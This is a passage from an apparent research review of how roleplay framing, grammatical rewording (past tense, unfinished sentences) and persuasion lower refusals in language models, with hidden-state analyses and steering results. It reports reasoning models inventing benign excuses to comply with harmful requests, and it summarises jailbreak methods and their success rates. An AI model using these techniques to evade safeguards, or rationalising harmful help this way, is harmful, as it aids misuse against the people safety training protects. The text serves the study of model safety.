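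The size and even the direction of this effect are hard to know. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared a neutral system message with none on 36 biology prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6% of the time in both conditions, while DeepSeek R1 refused 0.0% of the time with the message and 15.0% without it. Some of the judges differed between the two conditions, which may explain part of DeepSeek's change. If removing the message also made the models in the roleplay study refuse more, the headline comparison would understate the effect of roleplay.

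*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measured how system messages change a model's internal activity. Across its main group of 14 models, which included Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, minimal messages noticeably changed an average of 4.9% of layers, compared with 50.3% for messages that assigned a persona. This suggests that the missing message had a small effect, but the study used harmless questions and did not measure refusal.

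Gemma is a more direct check because its prompt format doesn't accept system messages, so it received none in either condition. Its refusal rate still fell from 52.7% to 4.2% on AdvBench and from 41.0% to 5.9% on HarmBench.

The factorial experiment avoids the problem for every model because the researchers kept the same system-message policy across all eight versions. The average refusal rate across the three models still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%. Roleplay therefore greatly reduces refusals in these models, even though the headline figures don't isolate its effect.

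The headline comparison also used a form of keyword matching instead of AI judges to label the responses of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Gemma's refusal rate for plain AdvBench requests was 52.7% under keyword matching and 98.8% under the AI judges in the factorial experiment. The factorial experiment used only about half of the requests, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because the smaller set would have to contain nearly all the requests that Gemma refused.

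### Uncertain labels and imperfect counterparts

The AI judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses (16%) as uncertain, and had labelled 8,001 of these as harmful compliance. The researchers calculated how much each result could change if all the uncertain labels and all the "other" labels were wrong in whichever direction changed it most. Adding task instructions to a scenario would still raise harmful compliance by 17.9 to 66.1 points, and adding a scenario to task instructions would raise it by 9.9 to 57.2 points. Adding a persona to the other two parts raised harmful compliance by 12.4 points on average across the four models, but this effect could range from −26.5 to 46.3 points. The interaction between scenario and task instructions without a persona could range from −10.2 to 64.4 points.

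Labeling errors are very unlikely to align this perfectly, so the interaction is probably real. But the researchers did not have people check a representative sample of the labels, so nobody knows the error rate.

The plain request is the same for all four templates, so each template should give the same refusal rate. But Llama's published average refusal rate on the 200 plain HarmBench requests was 58.4%, or 116.8 requests. Since that isn't a whole number, some identical prompts must have received different labels.

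A larger concern is that the judges labelled 32.2–43.4% of the answers to harmless requests as harmful compliance, depending on the model. These answers came from later runs with two of the templates, in which the researchers gave the models harmless counterparts of AdvBench requests with the scenario and task instructions but no persona. With Llama and the red-team template, 57.4% of the answers were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 14.3% were useful.

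The researchers could not tell whether the templates led the models to produce harmful material that nobody had asked for or the judges mistook defensive advice for harmful help. Either way, some of the harmful compliance in the main experiment may come from the template rather than the request inside it. The later runs used separate responses and updated judging, so subtracting their rates from those in the main experiment would be wrong.

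The researchers also found faults in the supposedly harmless counterparts of two AdvBench pairs in their collection. One counterpart was still harmful, and the other was malformed. Neither pair was in the factorial experiment, but no independent reviewers checked the remaining pairs.

### How far the results might apply

Each part is a whole passage, so the effect of the task instructions could come from the task, the rules or the output format. Each added passage also makes the prompt longer. None of the eight versions replaced a passage with neutral text of the same length, so length alone might explain some of the change.

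The experiment also kept the harmful request fixed, so it doesn't test whether jailbreaks succeed more often with a concrete goal than with a vague one. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses the same eight-version design to vary the request itself. A language model rewrote 147 requests to include or omit each of three parts: the harmful subject, the requested action and the specific detail. Combining the two designs would show whether roleplay changes the effect of a concrete goal.

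The choice of template clearly matters. In the larger comparison, Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 still refused 12.7–21.0% of requests in the historical template, but at most 1.5% in the academic one. The changed system message can't explain this difference, because neither template came with one. The intervals around the factorial results are narrow, but the researchers calculated them by repeatedly resampling the requests while keeping the same four models and four templates, so they give little indication of how the results would differ with a new template or model.

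The four models are also small and date from 2024 and 2025. In an additional test with the red-team template, the larger Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful help on 34.2% of AdvBench requests, compared with 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on about half of those requests. Letting Qwen3-14B reason before answering made less difference. Its rate of harmful help fell from 97.4% to 91.1% on AdvBench and barely changed on HarmBench.

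Newer models may resist simple roleplay better. *PsychoSafe* (2026) found that a Qwen3.5 model complied with 16.1% of requests reworded as roleplay, a lower rate than for the plain requests. That result is consistent with the factorial experiment, in which a persona or a scenario alone also had little effect.

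## What changes inside the model when framing prevents a refusal

Framing could prevent a refusal either by stopping the model from recognising that a request is harmful or by stopping that recognition from triggering a refusal. The difference matters for detectors that rely on the model's recognition of harm, because they can't work if the framing removes it. For roleplay, most of the evidence from the numbers a model computes while reading a prompt supports the second explanation, but some other jailbreaks seem to weaken the recognition itself.

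### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. A token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The prompt ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's answer, so their hidden states can depend on everything in the prompt.

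Researchers can treat a hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the direction that corresponds to a property, they often average the hidden states of prompts that have the property, do the same for prompts that lack it, and subtract one average from the other. They can then measure how far a new hidden state lies along that direction. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its hidden states while it runs. Measurement alone can only show a correlation, but if steering changes the model's behaviour while the prompt stays the same, the edited activity has a causal influence on that behaviour.

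In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) identified a direction that controls refusal. Adding or removing it changed whether models refused. They also found that some jailbreaks that add a string of text after the request suppress activity along this direction. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that later researchers found several independent refusal directions, so Arditi's is probably not the only one.

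### Separating recognition of harm from refusal

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a refusal direction doesn't show whether the model recognises harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated recognising harm from refusing by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

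Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at two positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer, they were closer to harmless requests that the model answered. The grouping therefore depended on harmfulness at the first position and on refusal at the second. The directions for the two properties were also nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0).

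Steering along either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would distinguish them. They added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally did not change it.

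The first of these results is the more convincing. "No" is a correct answer about the cake, but a push towards refusal might be enough to produce that word. Steering along the refusal direction also produced "No" for a request to make a bomb, where the correct answer was "Certainly". The refusal direction may therefore make the words of a refusal more likely without affecting the model's assessment of harm. When a reader questioned whether answering "No" counts as refusing, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the effect may be shallow in this sense.

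The jailbreak prompts tested generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some of them. This supports the second explanation for those prompts, but not for all jailbreaks.

Models may also lack a single direction for harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an online study of how the open model Olmo 3 7B changed during training, found that different categories of harm did not converge on one direction.

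### Measuring the effect of roleplay

Chowdhury and colleagues measured what happens at two similar positions in their roleplay prompts. One was the text of the request and the other was the start of the answer. Their matched pairs of harmful and benign requests allowed them to calculate a score in three steps:

1. Subtract the average hidden state of the plain benign requests from that of the plain harmful ones. The result, r, is the normal contrast between harmful and benign requests.
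2. Do the same with the requests inside a roleplay template. The result is d.
3. Compare d with r:

score = (d · r) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means the contrast, measured in the normal direction, is as strong in the roleplay prompt as in the plain one, and a score of 0 means no contrast remains in that direction.

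Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the normal contrast was r = (4, 2). Then r · r = 16 + 4 = 20. If the contrast in the roleplay prompt is (3, 2), the score is (12 + 4) / 20 = 0.8. If it is (1, −1), the score is (4 − 2) / 20 = 0.1. The second contrast is shorter than r and points in a different direction, and either change can lower the score.

The researchers used only requests the model refused in plain form. They compared the requests it stopped refusing when they were put in a roleplay template with those it still refused. The table shows the average scores in the last quarter of the layers.

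| Test set and model | Request: refusal lost | Request: refusal kept | Answer start: refusal lost | Answer start: refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench, Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| AdvBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| HarmBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| HarmBench, Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
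| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The contrast between harmful and benign requests remained strong at the request, whether or not the model went on to refuse. It was much weaker at the start of the answer, especially when the framing prevented a refusal. Qwen3-14B showed the same drop, from 0.76 to 0.07 on AdvBench, but it no longer refused any of the requests, so there were no refusals to compare against. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B and in roleplay prompts written by a program.

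Most of the contrast at the start of the answer disappeared even when the model still refused. There was also no fixed score below which refusals stopped. On AdvBench, Llama's average score was 0.26 for requests that it stopped refusing in the historical template, but only 0.15 for requests that it still refused in the military one. However, in all 20 combinations of model, test set and template that had both kinds of request, the average score was higher for those that the model refused.

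Some of these groups were very small. With the academic template, for example, Llama continued to refuse only four of 457 AdvBench requests. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the analysis without the smallest groups and with a shared reference contrast, and the difference remained.

The drop at the start of the answer came from the contrast both getting shorter and changing direction. On AdvBench, when the three models in the table stopped refusing, the contrast at the start of the answer was 17–29% of its normal length, and its cosine similarity to the normal contrast was 0.35–0.53. At the request, these figures were 88–99% and 0.81–0.83.

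The scores at the request are high partly because a token's hidden state can't depend on later text, so the task instructions that follow the request can't affect the request's hidden states. Only the persona and the part of the scenario before the request could have weakened the contrast there. The scores therefore show that this earlier text left most of the contrast intact, but not that a signal travelled from the request and was blocked on the way to the answer.

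The lack of a system message in the roleplay prompts is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, because Gemma never received a system message and showed the same pattern.

### Restoring refusal by editing hidden states

To test whether activity at the start of the answer affects refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how much of the normal contrast was missing in the roleplay prompts and added it back, which they called repair. With the best settings, Llama then refused 100% of the harmful requests it had previously answered under each of the four templates, on both test sets. Gemma refused 76–100%, and Qwen2.5 refused 71–100%. When they removed the normal contrast from plain harmful requests, refusals fell sharply in these three models.

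These results show that activity at the start of the answer can control refusal, but the reported rates are probably too optimistic. The researchers calculated each edit from the same requests they tested it on, and they reported the best rates from many combinations of layer and strength. The best edits for these three models also added 1.5 to 3 times the missing contrast, so they did more than return the model to its normal state. Results for Qwen3-14B were inconsistent. On AdvBench, repair raised refusals by 99.2 percentage points in the red-team template but by only 0.2 in the military one.

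The researchers applied repair only to harmful requests, so those results don't show whether the model would still answer harmless ones. A separate steering experiment tested this. For prompts with a scenario and task instructions, they calculated the average change that the scenario made to the hidden states and steered in the opposite direction. They calculated this edit on one set of requests and tested it on another. The table gives the change in refusal rates, averaged over two templates and two layers.

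| Model | Harmful requests (points) | Benign requests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +13.9 | +0.3 |

Steering Gemma increased refusals more for benign requests than for harmful ones. This kind of steering adds the same numbers to the hidden states for every request, so it can make the model more likely to refuse without making it better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

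But refusal rates may overstate how much useful help was lost. With the military template, only 9.3% of Gemma's answers to benign requests were useful before the edit, and most were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. After the edit at one of the layers, Gemma refused every benign request, but 43.4% of the refusals also included useful help.

A more targeted edit in Llama reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points while raising refusals of benign requests by only 0.4 points. The researchers ran each request with and without the scenario, then copied the output of three attention heads, components that combine information from different tokens, from the run without the scenario into the run with it. Copying is more selective because each request receives the heads' output for that same request without the scenario, and Llama rarely refuses benign requests without a scenario. But few of Llama's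 benign answers were useful even before this edit, so the test provides little evidence about whether it would preserve good answers.

### Jailbreaks that weaken the harm signal

Earlier work on a wider range of jailbreaks instead supports the first explanation, that the model no longer recognises the harm. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared hidden states with a harmfulness direction and found that, in most of their models, successful jailbreaks had a much weaker harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. But they found no clear relationship between how far a jailbreak reduced the signal and how often it worked, so the reduction can't be the whole explanation.

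Ball and colleagues may disagree with Zhao and colleagues partly because the two groups defined harmfulness differently. Ball and colleagues checked their harmfulness direction by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions. Zhao and colleagues later showed that adding a refusal direction has the same effect, so this check can't be used to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. Some of the drop in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues measured may therefore have been a drop in the refusal signal.

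Where in the prompt the measurement is taken could also matter. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the request alone, while a measurement at the end of the instruction can come after much of the jailbreak text and be affected by it.

Different jailbreaks may also work in different ways. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals for three attacks while the model read the prompt. DAN, a well-known roleplay prompt, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, which fits the results for other roleplay prompts. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both signals. PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, reversed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal. The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a jailbreak must suppress the refusal signal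 to succeed.

With DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again once the model was writing its answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal returned too late to change the model's response.

### Do jailbreaks share a mechanism?

Ball and colleagues also calculated a direction for each type of jailbreak. The directions were similar, and steering with the direction from one type could make other types less successful. From this they concluded that different jailbreaks share an underlying mechanism.

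Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found evidence against this. They tested 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made with 35 methods and 300 harmful requests, on five open-weight models. They then trained probes (small classifiers) to predict from the hidden state of the prompt's last token whether an attempt would succeed. Half of the attempts in the training and test data had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

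When the test data contained the same methods as the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of the training data in turn. On the missing method, average accuracy was usually below 70% and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the probes for the Mistral model, which had less safety training, consistently did well on the missing method.

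Kirch and colleagues concluded that different methods exploit different features of prompts. The probes may instead have partly learned to recognise the methods. On the Mistral model, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one over 90%, so a probe that could identify the best method would predict many successes without detecting why it worked. Such a probe would have no basis for predicting whether a new method would succeed.

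The steering results are also weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because steering might simply make a model more likely to refuse. That would work against many jailbreaks even if they succeed for different reasons. So neither the probes' failure to transfer nor the success of steering settles whether jailbreaks share a mechanism. But the probe results do show that a probe with high accuracy on known jailbreaks may fail to detect new ones.

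The probes did identify activity that can affect compliance in general. When Kirch and colleagues edited hidden states in the direction a probe associated with success, the rate of harmful answers nearly doubled. Edits in the opposite direction reduced it about as well as extra safety training did. Edits based on probes that could detect patterns more complex than a single direction had larger and more reliable effects. But the researchers tested the edits on 100 plain harmful requests, so the results don't show that any particular jailbreak works through this activity.

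### Reasoning models that supply their own framing

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can introduce a harmless framing that the user never gave. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes a model that was asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, then helped. Other models assumed that a request was for fiction, education or research.

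Yong and Bach tested open-weight models before and after they were trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and coding. They used the 313 harmful requests that Souly and colleagues had collected, with no jailbreak added. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, compared with 60–95% for the versions trained to reason. This measure is fairly loose, because it counts any answer rated at least 2 on a harm scale from 1 to 5. Depending on the model, 20–60% of the harmful answers followed reasoning that contained at least one such excuse, so these excuses don't explain the rest.

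In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models classified 95–99% of the requests as unsafe. The second result is weaker than it looks because every request in the test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

The researchers also measured how individual sentences changed the hidden states of one model, s1.1-7B, along one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness. Across 102 hand-checked examples, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. They then went back to just before each excuse and had the model generate new sentences until one contained no excuse. These replacements changed the scores by only −0.2 and +0.1. Since the earlier text was the same, the content of the excuse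 seems to have caused the larger changes.

So a model can recognise harm at first and then weaken that signal as it reasons. The roleplay measurements could not capture this because Chowdhury and colleagues took them before the model wrote anything.

After s1.1-7B had written an excuse, Yong and Bach steered it back towards perceiving harm, and it refused more often. Before steering, it had outlined how to carry out the harmful request about 90% of the time. They interpret the increase in refusals as evidence that lower perceived harm leads to compliance, although this kind of steering might also promote refusal directly.

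Even in this model, the excuses are only part of the cause. Its compliance score was already high at the end of the prompt, before it had reasoned, while the original model's score was strongly negative. Adding just 50 examples of safety reasoning to its training data raised its refusal rate above 95%. About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway.

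## Changing only the grammatical form of a request

Models sometimes answer a harmful request they would otherwise refuse when it is phrased as an unfinished sentence or as a question about the past. These changes work without any persona or scenario, which should make them a good way to test mismatched generalization, the idea that models learn to refuse in only some of the kinds of text they can understand. The test is often not clean, however, because changing the form also changes what the request asks for.

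### Unfinished sentences

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, tested 210 harmful questions on six open-weight models: two sizes of Gemma 3, two sizes of Qwen3, and Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction training. The complete version of each question ended with a question mark. For the unfinished versions, they replaced the question mark with a comma and added the first few words of an answer. They used nine kinds of answer opening for each question, which made 1,890 unfinished prompts.

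Another model, Gemma-3-12B, scored the harm in each response from 0 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a success. This standard is very loose, since the judge's own instructions describe scores up to 0.2 as containing no harmful content. But unfinished questions also did better under stricter standards:

| Score a response had to exceed | Complete questions | Unfinished questions |
|---|---|---|
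| 0 | 26.4% | 38.4% |
| 0.2 | 22.5% | 35.6% |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 25.0% |
| 0.8 | 9.2% | 17.5% |

The choice of judge didn't change the direction of the result either. For one kind of opening on Llama, human judges put the success rate at 24.8% for complete questions and 47.1% for unfinished ones. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 5.7% and 18.1%.

A bigger concern is that the main results seem to come from prompts sent without a chat template, because Llama's rate for complete questions in the comparison of judges matches its rate without the template. The template normally marks where the model's answer begins. Without it, the model just continues the text, so it finishes the user's sentence. Kim and colleagues also tested two models with and without the template.

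| Model | Chat template | Complete questions | Unfinished questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 42.4% | 65.5% |

With the template, the gap on Llama shrank to 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance with 210 questions. On Qwen3-4B, it grew from 8.3 to 23.1 points. The effect can therefore persist in normal chat use, but it clearly did so on only one of the two models.

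The researchers also report that recent models resist both kinds of prompt better, but the template results only partly support this. Without the template, the newer Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to fewer unfinished questions than Llama did, but with it, Qwen3-4B gave more than three times as many. The models also come from different developers and vary in size, so age may not explain the differences.

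The evidence on closed models is weak. GPT-4o had lower average harm scores than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo for all nine openings, but every average for both models was below 0.1. Other closed services often cut responses short, which prevented a full comparison.

### Why some openings work better than others

Openings that introduced a method or a numbered step produced the most harmful answers. Openings that marked the answer as hypothetical or as a correction were less effective than the complete questions.

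Kim and colleagues suggest that hypothetical wording creates "psychological distance" and that a correction acts as a "cognitive brake", but they didn't test either idea. Their description of the nine categories also suggests that hypothetical wording should help an attacker, because the model may struggle to tell a simulation from a real plan. If hypothetical wording could plausibly help or hinder an attacker, the result does little to support their explanation.

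They also propose a simpler explanation, that an opening works when a refusal would not fit after it. "I can't help with that" makes a normal sentence after "Actually", but not after a phrase that introduces a method. This resembles the attack in which Wei and colleagues made GPT-4 begin with an enthusiastic agreement. The explanation doesn't account for all the results, because the numbered-step opening had the lowest average harm score of the nine openings on GPT-4o. That opening also calls for a procedure in a set format, much like the task instructions in the roleplay experiments, so it changes more than the grammar.

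The timing of refusals fits the simpler account. Harmful material usually appeared before the end of the sentence, and refusals appeared after the sentence ended. The models also wrote more before refusing when the question was unfinished, and more still when the prompt included an instruction not to end the sentence.

To test this link, the researchers changed the activity of "termination neurons", which become more active around sentence-ending punctuation. In the 4B versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, raising this activity from a quarter of its normal level to twice its normal level made immediate refusals more common. At four times the normal level, refusals fell and the models wrote unrelated text instead. The end of a sentence therefore seems to give a model an opportunity to refuse. A prompt without the chat template also lacks the start-of-answer tokens where Chowdhury and colleagues restored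 refusals.

### Commands, questions and the past tense

The best-known study of grammatical form is *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), which used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for the direct requests to 57% with one rewording and 88% with up to 20 rewordings. Questions about the future reached 61% with up to 20 rewordings. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the past tense reached 53% and the future tense 5%. The researchers suggested that models may treat questions about history as less harmful than questions about the future.

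But besides changing the tense, the rewording turned many commands to write usable material, such as a tutorial, into requests for an account of how people had done something. Jordan's rewrites of milder requests showed that a similar change can remove most refusals. The change also affects the answers. OpenAI's o1 models had success rates of 78–84%, but some of the "successful" responses gave general information about writing an article instead of the article itself.

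*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these changes by putting the same 100 requests into eight grammatical forms. The table shows how many harmful requests Gemma-2-2B complied with in each form.

| Form of the request | Complied with, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Command | 0 |
| Statement | 2 |
| Passive question | 10 |
| Present-tense question | 11 |
| Future-tense question | 12 |
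| Past-tense question | 17 |
| Nominalized (action expressed as a noun) | 21 |
| Conditional | 24 |

Turning a command into a present-tense question accounts for 11 of the 17 points. The past tense adds the other six, a difference that could be due to chance with only 100 requests. In this small model, at least, asking a question seems to matter more than asking about the past.

Klerings and colleagues also tested 16 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, allowing ten tries per request. The conditional was the most successful form in every model, raising the success rate by 15 to 71 points over commands. The idea of psychological distance does not easily explain this result, because a conditional also describes something imagined, yet it made refusal less likely.

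Past-tense wording still worked on some later models. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most jailbreaks but were most vulnerable to past-tense requests. OpenAI's o3 resisted these requests better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied.

A response counted as a successful past-tense jailbreak can be harmful help or a reasonable answer to a different question. When a question about how to promote racism was rephrased in the past tense, both Claude models described segregation laws and propaganda, as a history book might. But o4-mini explained how restaurant owners had deceived health inspectors in enough detail for someone to copy them.

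Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three models from late 2025 with 60 requests about harms in Nigeria, including fraud, exam cheating and homemade guns. These are the rates of unsafe answers in English:

| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |

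Requests set in the past again produced the most unsafe answers, but these models also answered many of the direct requests, so their training may not have covered some of these harms well. The past versions also added a date, and the published example keeps its verb in the present tense, so the experiment tests historical framing more than grammar. Its automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 87% of a sample, and most disagreements were harmful answers that the judge missed. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain a gap as large as GPT-5.1's.

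### Whether a fixed answer format lowers refusal

A request can also dictate the form of the answer. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues studied this in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), using harmless labelling tasks, where every refusal is a false refusal. They asked 16 open-weight models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is and how offensive it is, usually from the point of view of someone in a particular demographic group. Some prompts left the answer open. Others told the model to reply only with a label, and the strictest of these added that it had to choose one of the options.

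On the offensiveness task, Gemma2-9B refused 39.7% of open prompts, Qwen1.5-32B 52.0% and Llama3-8B 54.6%. Their average refusal rates over all three formats were 13.2%, 17.3% and 23.5%. Each format made up about a third of the prompts, so Gemma and Qwen must have refused almost none of the prompts that required a label, and Llama 3 about 8% of them.

The two Llama 2 models seem to show the opposite. They refused 60.9% and 74.3% of the open prompts, but averaged 76.5% and 87.4% overall. If both sets of figures cover the same prompts, these models refused about 84% and 94% of the prompts that required a label. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues nevertheless list them as examples of models that refuse more when the answer is open.

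The prompt format made little difference to refusals when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most models almost never refused, and Llama2-7B refused 8.6% of the open prompts, 7.8% of those that asked only for a label and 10.4% of the strictest ones.

Where label-only prompts lowered refusal, the format may not be the only cause. In a statistical model of all the results, the six wordings that required a label had 77–86% lower odds of refusal than one of the open wordings. But another open wording, phrased more like a statement than a question, also had 81% lower odds. Prompt wording mattered less than the model, the task or the demographic group.

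The method of detecting refusals could exaggerate the effect of format. The researchers searched for typical refusal phrases at the start of each response, so an answer that opened with an apology and then gave the label counted as a refusal. An open prompt leaves more room for such answers.

These results come from harmless tasks whose answers are single labels, which can't contain instructions for a crime, so they don't show that a fixed format lowers refusal in general. The roleplay experiments used harmful requests but didn't test the output format on its own.

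### Why some requests are easier to obtain

Changing the grammatical form works better on some harmful requests than on others. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that past-tense wording succeeded almost every time on most models for hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. They suggest that requests in the second group contain more obvious warning words, though they didn't test this. The method was also less effective for very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, which is hard to turn into a question about history.

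Another possible reason is that some requests activate the model's refusal direction less strongly even without a jailbreak. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of apparently meaningless text that can make a model comply when added to a request. They measured how far each request's hidden state lay along the refusal direction before adding a suffix.

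Requests that lay further along it were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models, but the relationship was weak. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 0.76 on Vicuna, 0.89 on Qwen and 0.94 on Llama 3.2. On Llama 2, it multiplied the odds by about 1.2, but this reversal was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included the effects of the added text.

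The researchers then reworded each request ten times to see whether moving it along the refusal direction changed the success rate. The correlations were −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Both have the expected sign, but changes in alignment with the refusal direction explain less than 1% of the variation in success on Qwen and about 3% on Llama 3.2. A request's position along that direction therefore poorly predicts whether a particular rewording will work.

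### How well mismatched generalization explains the results

If mismatched generalization is the cause, training on the missing grammatical forms should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. When these examples made up 2% of the training data, the success rate of past-tense wording fell from 74% to 24%, while refusals of borderline harmless requests rose only from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the success rate fell to zero, but the model refused 22% of the borderline harmless requests. The 2% result is better evidence for mismatched generalization, because training with 5% may partly have taught the model to refuse more requests of every kind.

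Klerings and colleagues found that three public datasets used to train chat models contained far more commands than questions. Training on more varied grammatical forms cut the jailbreak success rate of the most effective form from 85% to 8% without reducing general ability.

Separate work confirms that models can learn to rely on sentence patterns. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models on facts, using a different sentence pattern for each topic. The 7B model scored 0.92 when the pattern matched the topic and 0.51 when the pattern came from another topic. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the pattern, the model still scored 0.90 for giving the original answer.

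The models' hidden states also give modest evidence that models still detect the harm when only the grammatical form changes. Klerings and colleagues trained a classifier to tell harmful commands from harmless ones using these hidden states, and it was about as accurate on other grammatical forms. Its accuracy was only around 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

Amplifying a feature associated with commands in Gemma-2-2B made the model refuse every harmful request that it had previously answered in another form, but also about half or more of the harmless ones it had answered. Amplifying random features turned only 18% of the harmful answers into refusals on average. Command form therefore seems to promote refusal, but it isn't necessary for it, since the model also refused 98 of the 100 harmful statements.

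Unfinished questions fit the theory less well. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse 1,000 unfinished prompts with three kinds of ending. The model became clearly more resistant to the ending that introduced a method, but hardly more resistant to another of the three. Among endings left out of the training, resistance improved much only for the numbered step, and several others jailbroke the model more often than before.

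Mismatched generalization predicts the poor transfer to new openings. But the model also did not improve on an opening it had trained on, which suggests a further problem, especially since 394 examples were enough to fix much of the past-tense weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Competing objectives, the other explanation from Wei and colleagues, may account for this. To refuse mid-sentence, a model has to break off text that it learned to continue in earlier training, whereas it can begin its answer to a question about the past with a refusal.

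## Persuasion, request order and talk of testing

Flattery, an expert's name or an earlier refusal can change whether a model grants the same request. In two large studies, persuasion techniques raised compliance, but the results depended heavily on the comparison prompts. Making an excessive request first raised compliance on four models and lowered it on three. Models refused least often when their reasoning didn't mention a test, more often when it described the request as a test of their abilities, and most often when it described the request as a test of their safety.

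### Seven persuasion principles on a small model

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. Authority relies on an expert's backing, commitment on people's wish to act consistently, unity on a shared identity, and social proof on evidence that others do the same thing. The other three are liking, reciprocity and scarcity.

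The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. They paired each persuasive prompt with a matched control. In the authority prompt, the user said a famous AI developer had promised that the model would help, while in the control the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI. In the commitment prompt, the model granted a milder request, such as explaining how to make the flavouring vanillin, before it received the main request. The control was the main request alone.

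They ran 1,000 conversations for each version, for a total of 28,000 (2 × 7 × 2 × 1,000). GPT-4o mini also judged whether each reply did what the user had asked.

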